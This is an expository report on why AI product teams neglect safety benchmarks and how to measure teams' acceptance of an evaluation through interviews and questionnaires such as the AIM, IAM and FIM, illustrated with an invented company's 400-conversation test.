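Li and colleagues describe how non-use can perpetuate itself. Teams ignore a benchmark, or try it and drop it, without telling its developer, who then doesn't know whether an update would be worthwhile or where the benchmark doesn't meet their needs. Meanwhile, new risks emerge that older prompts would miss. One developer mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. The test items also end up in training data, and the scores of different models bunch together near the top. The benchmark becomes less relevant, which gives the next team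 less reason to use it.

Four of the five developers had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. One of the four had intended to, but lost the incentive after receiving no feedback. The fifth updated his regularly and estimated an expiry date for each dataset, because he assumed that models would be trained on any prompt he made public.

This loop is a plausible hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin in places. Only one developer clearly described giving up on maintenance for lack of feedback. Others blamed time, cost or the difficulty of getting new data, which feedback alone wouldn't fix. Li and colleagues interviewed only five people, mainly from their own network and social media, and didn't follow any benchmark over time to see whether users left as it aged.

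The same thing could happen inside the invented company. Its safety staff could easily ask their colleagues on the six product teams what is wrong with the scripts. If they don't, a team that thinks the conversations sound dated has no reason to say so, and the staff will keep using the old scripts.

### Teams that build their own tests

Teams often don't act even on the tests they write for their own products, so poor fit isn't the whole problem. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most were building products on models that other companies had trained, which makes them similar to the six product teams.

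The interviews confirm that such teams make little use of published benchmarks. Some consulted public rankings when choosing a model, but none ran a large benchmark suite on the finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Twelve began with a "vibe check", in which they tried out prompts and judged the replies by feel.

Yet 17 of the 19 had trouble turning their evaluation results into improvements. Some results were too vague. A woman who tried out a training chatbot found it patronizing, and the team accepted this but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the whole course of the conversation. Others were precise but had too many possible causes. A poor score can come from the wording of the instructions, the model, its settings or the part of the system that looks up documents, and often from several of these at once.

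One team measured groundedness, meaning whether the customer's documents support a chatbot's answers. An interviewee asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores. The developers would say only that they would watch for trends, and the interviewee suspected that they might ignore a score they didn't like. Another interviewee described colleagues who heard about problems late in development, released the product anyway and promised to deal with the problems later.

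Actionability therefore seems to matter more here than it did to Harvey's interviewees, who put validity first. Harvey and colleagues asked how people choose an instrument, when an invalid one is easy to reject, while van der Maden and colleagues asked about the whole course of evaluation, including what happens when the results arrive. Van der Maden and colleagues present the gap as a new discovery. It may be new in research on language models, but it resembles the case of the clinicians who gave their patients progress measures and then ignored the scores.

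Commercial incentives also affect which evaluations teams run. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people at model developers in September 2025 and examined the reports that accompanied 186 model releases. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, directly affect business metrics or are legally required. The reports covered sensitive content, such as hate speech, most consistently, and interviewees explained that companies worry it can damage their reputation. Bias got less attention, and one interviewee said that their side downplayed it in the current political climate. The reports show only what companies chose to publish. Anka Reuel also co-led the study by Hardy and colleagues, so the two studies aren't wholly independent.

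Teams don't seem to neglect all safety evaluations equally. Harvey and colleagues studied representational harms, for which the incentives are weak, so their findings may overstate the neglect of evaluations for dangers that companies take more seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and model evaluations for highly consequential release decisions, although the validity of these tests can be difficult to judge.

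### Two kinds of non-use

A log with no runs of a test doesn't show whether the team distrusts the test or can't use it. The split between "not useful" and "not used" doesn't quite separate these reasons, because a test can count as not useful when its results are valid but nobody can act on them. Asking whether the team believes the score would be true of its own system separates them more clearly.

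Suppose one of the invented company's teams is building a companion app for teenagers. It reads the 400 scripts and doubts the test is valid for its product, because its users don't write like that. Another team, which is building an assistant for hospitals, thinks the test is excellent, but its contracts forbid it to send conversations to the server that does the scoring. More evidence of validity might persuade the companion team, and moving the scoring to a different server might let the hospital team use the test, but neither change would help the other team.

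The reasons can be mixed. One of Harvey's interviewees thought that stakeholders couldn't confidently act on certain results because the measurements weren't valid enough. A team may also mention the server first because it is easier to tell a colleague about a contract than to say that the test is bad.

### Are the doubts about validity justified?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that practitioners often have good grounds for doubt. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. About 68% relied on a single prompt and a single reply, though a person in distress may reveal it only gradually. Only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established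 framework, regulation or social standard. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of replies that passed or failed. A pass rate ignores how serious each failure is, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. It also ignores how often people make the kind of request in question. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

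Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each type of query is. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But queries about self-harm made up only 0.05% of real ones, against 5.93% for sexual content. The formula gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (Yu and colleagues print a figure of about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

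The estimate is crude because it assumes that the model fails as often on real queries as on test prompts. It also leaves out severity, and a single failure on self-harm could be far worse than many on sexual content. But the estimate shows why Harvey's interviewees found bare scores hard to interpret. If two of the invented company's assistants each fail 2% of the 400 conversations, the companion app may give unsafe advice every day while the spreadsheet helper almost never does.

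In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, on 53 models. They adapted two checks from the social sciences: convergent validity, which requires measures of the same concept to agree, and discriminant validity, which requires measures of different concepts to agree less. For instance, two thermometers should rank rooms in the same order from cold to hot, and that order shouldn't simply be the order from dark to bright.

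Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as "bias" or "refusal" (declining harmful requests). They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the top models no longer stood out and four because of problems with the answer format. They then ranked the models on each remaining benchmark and calculated how well the rankings matched.

Benchmarks said to measure the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked models similarly, but those said to measure the same safety property often did not. Among benchmarks labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection", many correlations were close to zero or negative. A company choosing the least biased of several models could easily have picked a different one if it had used a different bias benchmark.

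Some benchmarks appear to measure something other than what their names suggest. One question in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, asks who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced about women or because it reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, their rankings correlated more strongly with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

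A benchmark's results can also depend more on how it scores answers than on what it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple-choice questions, exact matching of free answers, or a language model as judge. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

A benchmark can be well made and still agree only weakly with others. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, in which case good measures of each would disagree. Experts don't always agree on what counts as harm either. The mental health specialist among Li's interviewees needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring clinicians closer to agreement. Some safety benchmarks did pass the checks. Benchmarks for over-refusal, which test whether a model turns down harmless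 requests, ranked models in nearly the reverse order of refusal benchmarks, as one would expect if cautious models refuse more requests of every kind.

Three of Harvey's co-authors also worked on this study, so researchers who collected practitioners' doubts also helped test them. The study's researchers have released the models' outputs and scores so others can check the result.

Companies sometimes use a benchmark despite doubts about its validity. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that a safety benchmark's adoption in research papers correlates with its authors' prominence and with whether its code runs, but not with the quality of the code. These findings are compatible with what practitioners told interviewers if companies publish familiar scores for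 outsiders but use other tests for their own decisions, as Li's industry interviewees described.

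## Choosing whom to ask and interviewing them

To find out why a team ignores a test, an assessor has to interview the people involved, and who they are depends on what the test is for. The assessor therefore starts by listing the decisions the test should inform, along with who makes each one, by when, and what result would change it.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision and the person who will use the result before they design anything. It also recommends that everyone agree at that stage on the level that counts as dangerous, because a dispute does more damage once the results are in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting checklist based on 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Under its "decision linkage" item, evaluators state which decisions the results inform and which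 outcomes would trigger a particular action, such as blocking a release, redesigning the system or monitoring it more closely.

*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at universities and companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that every metric and evaluation should have a clear role in decision-making. For some, that role is only to show developers a weakness they can fix, so the decision doesn't have to be about a launch.

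The kind of evidence needed also depends on the decision. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that one confirmed severe failure can justify a repair even if nobody knows how common it is, but choosing between two versions requires testing both under the same conditions. Their template has fields for alternatives to the proposed action, the person who owns the risk and a review date.

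Nobody has shown that all this leads to better decisions, though it is sensible. Palia and colleagues call their own method a proposal that still needs testing. Long forms also have drawbacks. Chou and colleagues disagreed about how much structure to demand in records of product experiments, because some thought that demanding more would produce false precision and poor answers from annoyed colleagues. Four columns are probably enough to start with.

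For the invented company, the table might look like this. The deadlines and limits are also invented.

| Decision | Who makes it | By when | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples to add to the model's training data | Lead training engineer | Two weeks before each training round | The same kind of mistake in five or more conversations |
| Whether the companion app should pass more conversations to a helpline | Companion app's product manager | Ten days before launch | Any unsafe reply to a user who mentions suicide |
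| Whether to filter the hospital assistant's replies | Hospital team's lead engineer | Ten days before launch | Any unsafe reply, but the team can't send conversations to the scoring server |
| Whether to add safeguards to the spreadsheet helper | Spreadsheet team's product manager | Ten days before launch | No score would, unless logs showed that distressed users reach it |
| Whether to release an assistant | Release committee | Three days before launch | Nobody knows |

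The last cell largely explains why no release has ever changed. Suppose the committee agrees to delay any assistant that gives unsafe advice in more than four of the 400 conversations (1%). An assistant with exactly a 1% risk of giving unsafe advice in each conversation would exceed that limit by chance in about 37% of runs. The committee therefore has to decide in advance whether a team whose assistant fails can run the test again, and which score would count. Otherwise the team could keep running the test until the assistant passed.

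### Whose judgement to seek

The people in the second column are the first to interview, but others also have a stake. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, would also consult those who use the findings or are accountable for them, and those who gain or lose from how the criteria are set.

*Social validity assessments* (Schwartz and Baer, 1991) sorts the people to ask into four groups. As Agana and colleagues explain, direct consumers receive a service, and indirect consumers, such as a child's parents or teachers, are strongly affected by it without receiving it. The immediate community is the people who regularly deal with either group, such as neighbours or a bus driver. The extended community is the people who live in the same area but may never meet these consumers.

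An AI assistant and its evaluation are different services with different direct consumers. The assistant's direct consumers are its users, while the evaluation's are the teams that act on the information it provides. Users are indirect consumers of the evaluation, because the quality of the advice they get depends on what those teams do with the score. The immediate community includes support staff who read users' complaints, nurses who work alongside the hospital assistant and parents of teenagers who use the companion app. The extended community includes regulators and the wider public. Kazdin would add expert judges, in this case clinicians experienced with people in distress.

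The list should also include anyone who could stop the evaluation. Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes Schwartz and Baer, who describe such people as "going to do something about their disapproval". At the invented company, one of them could be an engineer who maintains the release software and can switch the test off.

### Should harmed users have a say?

It isn't obvious whether a user of the companion app who mentioned suicide and got dangerous advice should help decide if the 400-conversation test is acceptable.

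One argument for asking this user is that they are the one harmed by a bad test. A product team has an interest in a test that its assistant passes, and there may be nobody else in the discussion with an equally strong interest in a test that finds failures. ABAI's *Read & Reflect* quotes Wolf's view that "whether or not the program is helpful can be evaluated only by the consumer". Other people are often poor substitutes. Baiden and colleagues note that ratings of autism treatments usually come from parents or the people delivering them, and the autistic adults they surveyed rejected some common goals of those treatments.

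A company can ask experts to help design a safety test, but expertise alone doesn't settle which standard the test should apply. Twelve clinicians helped to design *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in conversations with distressed teenagers, and seven of them were chosen only after a paid trial in which they wrote and reviewed scenarios. Clinicians know things about risk that most users don't. But according to *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), mental health experts often disagree about the right response to the same person, even when they have similar training. Somebody then has to choose between defensible standards, and that choice is partly a judgment about which mistakes are worse.

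There are serious arguments against consulting users. They neither run the test nor act on it, so their approval is weak evidence of whether a team will use it. Most can't judge whether a scoring rule is reliable. People who were harmed are also unrepresentative of users. They may reasonably want an assistant that refuses to discuss suicide at all, but users who found such conversations helpful would lose that help and may never hear about the consultation. Taking part could also be painful for those who were harmed. And if every affected group had a veto, groups that want opposite things could each block a test.

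These are good arguments against a veto, but they don't justify leaving users out. Wolf's three questions suggest a way to divide the work. Users can help judge goals and effects: which replies are harmful, which are worst, whether the scripts sound like real people, and whether an assistant that now passes has become useless to them. The reliability of the scores is a technical matter, and the teams should judge whether the test fits into a release schedule.

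The assessor should report users' judgements separately from the teams'. If the teams rate a test 5 out of 5 and harmed users rate it 1, an average of 3 hides their disagreement. The company could also agree to answer users' objections in writing, even when it rejects them.

Health researchers have involved service users in several ways without giving them a veto. *Involvement of people who use alcohol and other drug services* reviewed how researchers developed 30 measures of patients' experience. For four measures, service users or their representatives sat on an advisory group or had a formal way to advise it. Researchers developed six in formal partnership with an organization run by service users. For two, people who had used such services led the research or helped analyse the data.

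### The interview

Holmes and colleagues observe that documents can supply an organization's formal policies, but learning about incentives, informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people. General questions about the value of testing work poorly in these interviews, since clinicians' answers to them barely predicted what they used.

It is better to begin with one recent case in which the team used the test or could have used it and didn't. The interviewer walks through the case in order, then asks about goals, procedures and effects, and leaves until last the question of what would have changed the decision. By then the interviewee has described what actually happened, which makes it harder to invent a principled reason. For the invented company, the questions could be:

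1. When did your team last get a result from the 400-conversation test, or last decide not to run it?
2. What happened, from start to finish? Who opened the result, and what did they do next?
3. Is unsafe advice to distressed users a problem worth your team's time in this product? (goals)
4. Did anything about the scripts, the scoring, the work involved or who saw the score bother you? (procedures)
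5. What did you learn that you didn't already know, and did the test cause any trouble you hadn't expected? (effects)
6. How would you explain the score to a new colleague?
7. What result would have made you do something different? If there had been twice as many failures, what would have happened?

The interviewer asks the sixth question because people can accept a result they don't understand. Karlsson and colleagues treat comprehensibility as part of social validity, alongside acceptability and importance. If the team never ran the test, the interviewer can skip the fifth and sixth questions and ask instead what would have persuaded the team to run it.

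Harvey and colleagues used a similar order in their one-hour interviews. They first asked practitioners to describe an evaluation from start to finish, then went through a list of possible problems and asked about any the person hadn't raised. Asking from a list catches problems people forget to mention, but it can also suggest ones they hadn't thought of, so the notes should record whether each objection was volunteered or prompted.

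### Coding the answers

Coding means labeling passages in interview transcripts so that the researcher can compare them. A short scheme for the invented company might have six codes.

| Code | The interviewee... | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Says whether the behaviour matters in this product | "Nobody confides in a spreadsheet." |
| Procedure | Comments on the scripts, scoring, effort or access to scores | "Teenagers don't write like that." |
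| Effect | Says whether the result was worth having | "Support had told us that in March." |
| Barrier | Describes an obstacle outside the test's content | "Our contract forbids it." |
| Action | Says whether the result showed what to do | "Is 11 failures bad?" |
| Decision rule | Names a result that would have changed the decision, or says none would | "At 20, I'd have called the committee." |

One passage can have several codes. If a product manager says, "We got the score the night before launch, and nobody could tell me whether 11 was bad," the coder marks both a barrier and a problem with action. Faster scoring would fix only the barrier, which is the late score. The coder should also note whether the speaker was there or is repeating what a colleague said.

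A list of codes made in advance will miss some problems. Harvey and colleagues started with codes for their seven desirable properties and added new ones for problems that didn't fit. The first author then reread every transcript using the longer list, at least one other author coded each transcript again, and the team discussed any disagreements.

### When to stop recruiting

Interview researchers usually stop at saturation, when several interviews in a row add nothing new. Harvey and colleagues reached it after 12 interviews, and *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reached it after 15.

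Saturation, the point where new interviews raise no new objections, is weaker evidence than it sounds that every objection has been found. If a share *p* of practitioners has an objection, the chance that *n* randomly chosen interviewees all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 12 interviewees, there is a 28% chance of missing an objection held by one practitioner in ten. The formula assumes random selection. An interviewer who talks to five friends on the same team may hear nothing new after the second, even if practitioners elsewhere have other objections.

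The invented company could interview at least one person for each row of its decision table, including every member of the release committee. It could then continue until three interviews in a row, each with someone from a different team, produced no new code.

### What goes wrong

Many practitioners can't or won't give interviews. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. They found the other 11 participants through professional networks, social media and referrals. Those who declined often cited confidentiality agreements, and some who took part refused to answer certain questions for the same reason. Many people turned down interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), some of them on the advice of company lawyers. Two multinationals refused to take part in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* after internal risk assessments,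 so the researchers turned to smaller companies.

Former employees may be easier to reach. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) drew on 26 interviews with people who worked on AI ethics or had done so within the past three years. Former employees have less to fear from a manager, but they may still be bound by an agreement, remember events badly or hold a grudge.

Confidentiality is a problem inside a company too. Harvey and colleagues removed identifying details from transcripts, deleted the recordings and let interviewees check their quotations. At the invented company, those steps wouldn't be enough, because everyone would know who "a product manager on the companion app" was. The assessor may have to describe objections without naming the team.

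Recruiting acquaintances makes refusals less likely but skews the sample. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports that the researcher at first wanted to approach only industry experts they already knew, for the safety of both sides. *Going public* (2023) recruited through 47 personal invitations to people in the AI industry and posts on two "responsible tech" message boards. The sample was still small, and many interviewees already had an interest in ethical AI or public participation. People who think safety tests are a waste of time are unlikely to read such boards, let alone volunteer. An assessor inside a company can avoid some of this bias by taking names from the decision table and recording who refused.

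People also want to look competent and to please whoever is asking. An engineer may find it less embarrassing to call a test invalid than to admit they never opened the results. In *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, a study of three autistic boys, caregivers approved of the procedures on a questionnaire, but two of the three told the researchers that the procedures might be complicated to carry out at home. Baiden and colleagues warn of the same bias when the clinicians who provide a treatment also hand out the forms. The company's safety staff shouldn't interview teams about their own test. The interviewer can ask to see the message or ticket in which the team discussed the score.

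The people who built the test are the easiest to interview, but they should not be the only ones interviewed. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* cites research in which developers' studies of their own tools tended to report better predictions than independent studies did. That research was about accuracy, but developers are probably at least as biased about whether colleagues like their test. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* used 25 interviews, including four with people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, because the researchers wanted to hear from those ethics staff had to deal with. At the invented company, most interviews should be with people like these four.

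Interviews should also take place early. Schwartz and Baer wanted dissatisfied consumers to complain while there was still time to respond, and Agana and colleagues note that anonymous feedback collected after a programme has ended is hard to act on. If the companion team says teenagers don't write like the scripts, the safety staff can do much more about it before testing six assistants than after.

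## Measuring acceptance with questionnaires

Interviews can reveal why a team objects to a test, but they make it hard to compare different teams, or the same team before and after a revision. A short questionnaire makes both comparisons easier if everyone understands the statements the same way. Many health researchers use Weiner and colleagues' questionnaires, which measure acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility separately.

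### The twelve statements

The scale for acceptability is the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM), and the one for appropriateness is the Intervention Appropriateness Measure (IAM). Feasibility has its own scale, the Feasibility of Intervention Measure (FIM). All three have four statements, with a blank for the name of whatever people are rating. For the invented company's test, they would read like this:

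| Scale | Statements |
|---|---|
| AIM | The 400-conversation test meets my approval. The test is appealing to me. I like the test. I welcome the test. |
| IAM | The test seems fitting. The test seems suitable. The test seems applicable. The test seems like a good match. |
| FIM | The test seems implementable. The test seems possible. The test seems doable. The test seems easy to use. |

People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and their score on a scale is the average of its four ratings. An engineer who answers 2, 3, 2 and 2 on the IAM scores 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Some researchers add the ratings instead, which gives a total from 4 to 20, so a 16 in one study can mean the same as a 4 in another. All the statements are favourable, so someone who ticks "agree" for every statement without reading them will score 4 on every scale.

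The scales are free and require no training. The official form, *Final version of the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM)*, lets users add a particular organization, situation or population to the IAM statements. Users are also asked to check and report how well the scales work each time they use or change them.

Questionnaire statements about a safety evaluation need this kind of rewording. A training engineer who reads "The test seems suitable" may think of the underlying model, while a product engineer may think of the spreadsheet helper. "The test seems suitable for the product I work on" is clearer. The FIM statements should also name the task, because a team may find it easy to run the test once but hard to run it before every release.

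Researchers have used the scales to rate assessments before. In *The California adverse childhood experiences screening roll-out* (2025), Viglione, Soon and colleagues reworded the AIM and FIM to ask clinicians about PEARLS, a questionnaire that screens children for abuse, neglect and other hardships. The 35 clinicians who used PEARLS gave it an average of 3.75 for acceptability and 4.0 for feasibility. Their answers work out to about 3.9 for "meets my approval" and 3.7 for "I like PEARLS". This small difference makes sense because a clinician can approve of asking about child abuse without liking the questions. An engineer might likewise approve of a test full of conversations with suicidal users without liking it.

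*Blurring the lines* (Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues, 2024) compares the AIM with a broader framework that divides acceptability into seven parts, including burden, ethics, perceived effectiveness and what a person has to give up. The AIM's four statements cover only one of the seven, how people feel about the thing they are rating. People could therefore give an unpleasant but necessary test a low AIM score even if they wanted to keep it.

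### How Weiner and colleagues tested the scales

Weiner and colleagues gave 31 statements to 63 judges (36 implementation researchers and 27 mental health professionals). The judges decided which of the three concepts each statement expressed and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. A correct choice counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, multiplied by the confidence, so a wrong choice made with 80% confidence scored −0.8. Most statements did well, but "This EBP seems reasonable" (EBP means evidence-based practice) had a median score of −0.5 as a measure of appropriateness, because judges more confidently assigned it to one of the other concepts. The researchers then chose the best five statements for each scale using factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together.

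Next, 326 American mental health counsellors each read a short story about a therapist considering measurement-based care, in which clinicians regularly measure patients' progress and use the scores to guide treatment. The researchers wrote different versions in which the therapist found this practice more or less acceptable, appropriate and feasible. The counsellors rated what the therapist seemed to think rather than their own opinions. The version they read explained about 40% of the variation in each score. Weiner and colleagues then dropped the weakest statement from each scale, leaving four per scale.

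They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements within a scale. It was 0.85 for acceptability, 0.91 for appropriateness and 0.89 for feasibility. When the answers to each statement vary by about the same amount, the formula is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between them. For a scale of four statements, an alpha of 0.91 means an average correlation of about 0.72.

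A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. "Fitting", "suitable" and "a good match" are close to synonyms, so people would probably rate them similarly even if the ratings had nothing to do with whether they used a practice. In *Inter-organizational alignment and implementation outcomes in integrated mental healthcare for children*, the IAM had an alpha of 0.97 among clinicians working in schools. This implies an average correlation of about 0.89 between its four statements, so the last three add little to the first.

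To test whether scores were stable, Weiner and colleagues had 95 of the counsellors read the same story again, typically about seven weeks later. The correlations were 0.80 for acceptability, 0.73 for appropriateness and 0.88 for feasibility. The researchers had adjusted these figures upward for measurement error by dividing each raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. Reversing the correction with the published alphas gives about 0.67, 0.65 and 0.78. The corrected figures estimate how stable the ratings would be without measurement error, but a company has to work with raw scores. Another 97 counsellors read the opposite story the second time, and their scores moved up or down as expected, so the scales can detect a change.

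### Can people tell the three concepts apart?

Using three scales is only worthwhile if people can rate a test differently on each, for example by finding it appropriate but not feasible. In the study with 63 judges, the correlations between the three factors ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, which seems very high for separate concepts. However, these correlations came from judges sorting statements, not from people rating a practice, and may partly reflect a tendency for judges who were confident about one concept to be confident about the others. A three-factor model also fitted the data better than a one-factor model.

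The counsellors' ratings are more informative, with correlations ranging from 0.36 to 0.77. The highest was between acceptability and appropriateness, but a mistake may have inflated it. The researchers planned eight versions of the story but failed to send out two, and in both of those the therapist's views on acceptability and appropriateness conflicted. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81 in the four versions where those views agreed and 0.36 in the two remaining versions where they conflicted. Weiner and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the AIM and IAM measure different things.

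The FIM distinguished feasibility from the other two concepts more clearly. The story's information about feasibility explained 31% of the variation in feasibility scores, and its information about the other two concepts explained no more than 2% each. Appropriateness scores were less distinct. Information about appropriateness explained 17% of their variation, and information about acceptability explained 6%.

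Fehlberg and colleagues tested the scales on people's own opinions. They surveyed Australian genetics clinicians about offering families additional genetic findings after testing a critically ill child. Fifty-three clinicians answered before the programme began and 40 answered about two years later. The correlations between the scales ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, so any two scales shared between about 27% and 66% of their variation. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly narrower range of 0.54 to 0.78.)

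The researchers also interviewed 14 clinicians. Although the interviewer defined each concept and asked about it separately, the clinicians often mixed them together. One described them as overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. Fehlberg and colleagues suggest that measuring acceptability alone might be enough, which would make surveys shorter.

But their own interviews give a good reason to measure feasibility separately. Clinicians could find the service acceptable and right for their role, yet think it infeasible because their department didn't treat it as core business and wouldn't pay for it. A survey with only the AIM could have missed this. For a safety evaluation, a small difference between AIM and IAM scores probably means little, but a large difference between either score and the FIM score deserves attention.

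### Do the scores predict adoption?

Weiner and colleagues left this question to a later study. The evidence since then is limited but mildly encouraging.

*Advancing Care Team Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems for Cancer Symptom Management* (Austin, Finney Rutten and colleagues, 2024) studied 94 cancer care staff at the Mayo Clinic and its affiliated hospitals in the American Midwest. The staff filled in all three scales before the launch of a system that collected patients' reports of symptoms such as pain and fatigue and alerted staff to severe ones. Three months after the launch, they reported how often they looked at the symptom scores, opened the alerts, and referred patients to a specialist nurse or discussed patients with one.

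After adjustment for professional role, each extra point on the AIM multiplied the odds of doing these things at least occasionally by 2.4 to 2.6, and each extra point on the IAM multiplied them by 2.0 to 2.5. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 would raise a 50% chance of opening the alerts to about 71%. The odds ratios for the FIM were 1.2 to 1.8, and none differed reliably from 1.

This seems to contradict the American survey in which practicality was the only attitude that independently predicted whether clinicians used standardized tools. The results may differ because the Mayo Clinic gave everyone the same system and sent people to fix technical problems, whereas a therapist in private practice has to arrange everything alone. But the Mayo study doesn't show that feasibility mattered less than acceptability. For opening alerts, the odds ratio was 1.8 for feasibility (95% confidence interval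 0.9 to 3.5) and 2.4 for acceptability (1.3 to 4.8), and these intervals are so wide that there could be little or no difference between the two. Austin and colleagues also point out that staff rated the programme as a whole, while the questions about adoption concerned specific tasks.

In Australia, Baffsky, Wong and colleagues (2026) followed 187 educators in 25 primary schools that were introducing a classroom behaviour programme. *Using a Multicomponent Implementation Strategy to Increase Adoption and Effectiveness* reports that educators whose scores rose were more likely to start using the programme. Estimated by repeatedly resampling the data, the correlations between the two changes were 0.31 for the AIM, 0.28 for the IAM and 0.23 for the FIM. The correlations in the original sample were higher, from 0.46 to 0.56, and lay above the confidence intervals around the resampled estimates.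 The link therefore seems real, but its size is unclear.

Its direction is also unclear, because scores and use changed over the same period. Teachers may have adopted the programme because they liked it, or come to like it after using it. The Mayo study is stronger on this point because staff gave their opinions before the system arrived. But both studies relied on what people said they did, so a company should also check its own records of use.

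### What counts as a good score?

None of the three scales has an accepted cut-off. The official form says that cut-offs and norms are not yet available, and *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (2026) still reports no established cut-off. Without norms, a company that gets a score of 3.8 can't tell whether that is high or low for a safety test.

Researchers sometimes use the midpoint of the scale as a rough cutoff for acceptance. In their review of social validity ratings, Agana and colleagues counted scores at or below the midpoint as dissatisfaction. O'Halloran, Sutton and Lane-Fall (2026), in *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility*, treated any score above 3 as favourable. These rules are easy to apply, but they would count a score of 3.1 as favourable even though it is barely above indifference.

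High scores can be hard to interpret too. O'Halloran and colleagues asked staff in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia about a planned metronome to help them give breaths at the right rate during resuscitation. The median was 4 on all three scales, and between 24% and 34% of respondents gave the highest possible answer to each statement. The researchers describe this as a ceiling effect, meaning that so many answers are near the top of the scale that it can't distinguish mild from strong approval. *Implementation of singing groups for postnatal depression* reports a clearer example, in which participants' median score reached 5 out of 5 on all three scales, so the median couldn't have registered any further improvement.

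O'Halloran and colleagues suggest adding more answer options, making the highest one more demanding (such as "strong endorsement with no reservations") or including open questions. Open questions are probably the better choice for a company, because changing the answer options would make scores harder to compare with other studies. They also give people room to explain their scores, since someone who scores a test 4 out of 5 may still have a serious complaint about it. *Measurement feedback system implementation in public youth mental health treatment services* combined the three scales with questions about what clinicians liked, what they disliked and what they needed to keep using the system.

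People may also quit the questionnaire partway through. Staff started the intensive care survey 133 times and finished it 107 times, and nearly all the unfinished surveys stopped at the grid of 12 statements. The statements may have seemed repetitive or a poor fit for a metronome, and some staff had seen them in earlier surveys. Nobody knows whether the people who stopped had a lower opinion of the metronome than those who finished. A company should therefore report how many people it asked and how many finished, along with the average score.

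Agana and colleagues warn that people may give more favourable ratings when they aren't anonymous. At the hypothetical company, someone outside the safety staff could collect the answers and pass on only group averages and anonymised comments.

Timing also matters. Agana and colleagues examined 165 behavioural studies published between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 123 asked for people's opinions after the intervention had ended, and none of those assessments led to a change in it. Some assessments made before or during an intervention did. The invented company could send the questionnaire after each team has seen one set of results but before the next release, when people know what the test is like and the staff can still change it.

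### Other questionnaires

Older questionnaires can be more suitable for other purposes, such as comparing treatments. Kazdin's Treatment Evaluation Inventory, which other researchers later shortened, and the Intervention Rating Profile both ask whether a treatment is acceptable. One study in Agana and colleagues' review used the Intervention Rating Profile before treatment began to ask about reward-based methods for problem behaviour. Many of the questions in both would need rewriting for a safety evaluation, which doesn't involve treating anyone.

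The Usage Rating Profile covers more of the reasons why people do or don't use something. The University of Connecticut describes a revised version for school interventions, which researchers tested with 1,005 primary school teachers. Its 29 statements cover six subscales: acceptability, understanding, feasibility, family-school collaboration, system climate and system support. In a later study of vocabulary teaching, children did better in ordinary lessons where staff rated the school's climate more highly. In more intensive lessons, feasibility ratings predicted the children's performance instead. This is evidence that conditions in an organization can matter as well as opinions of the method, though it concerns what children learned rather than whether teachers used the method.

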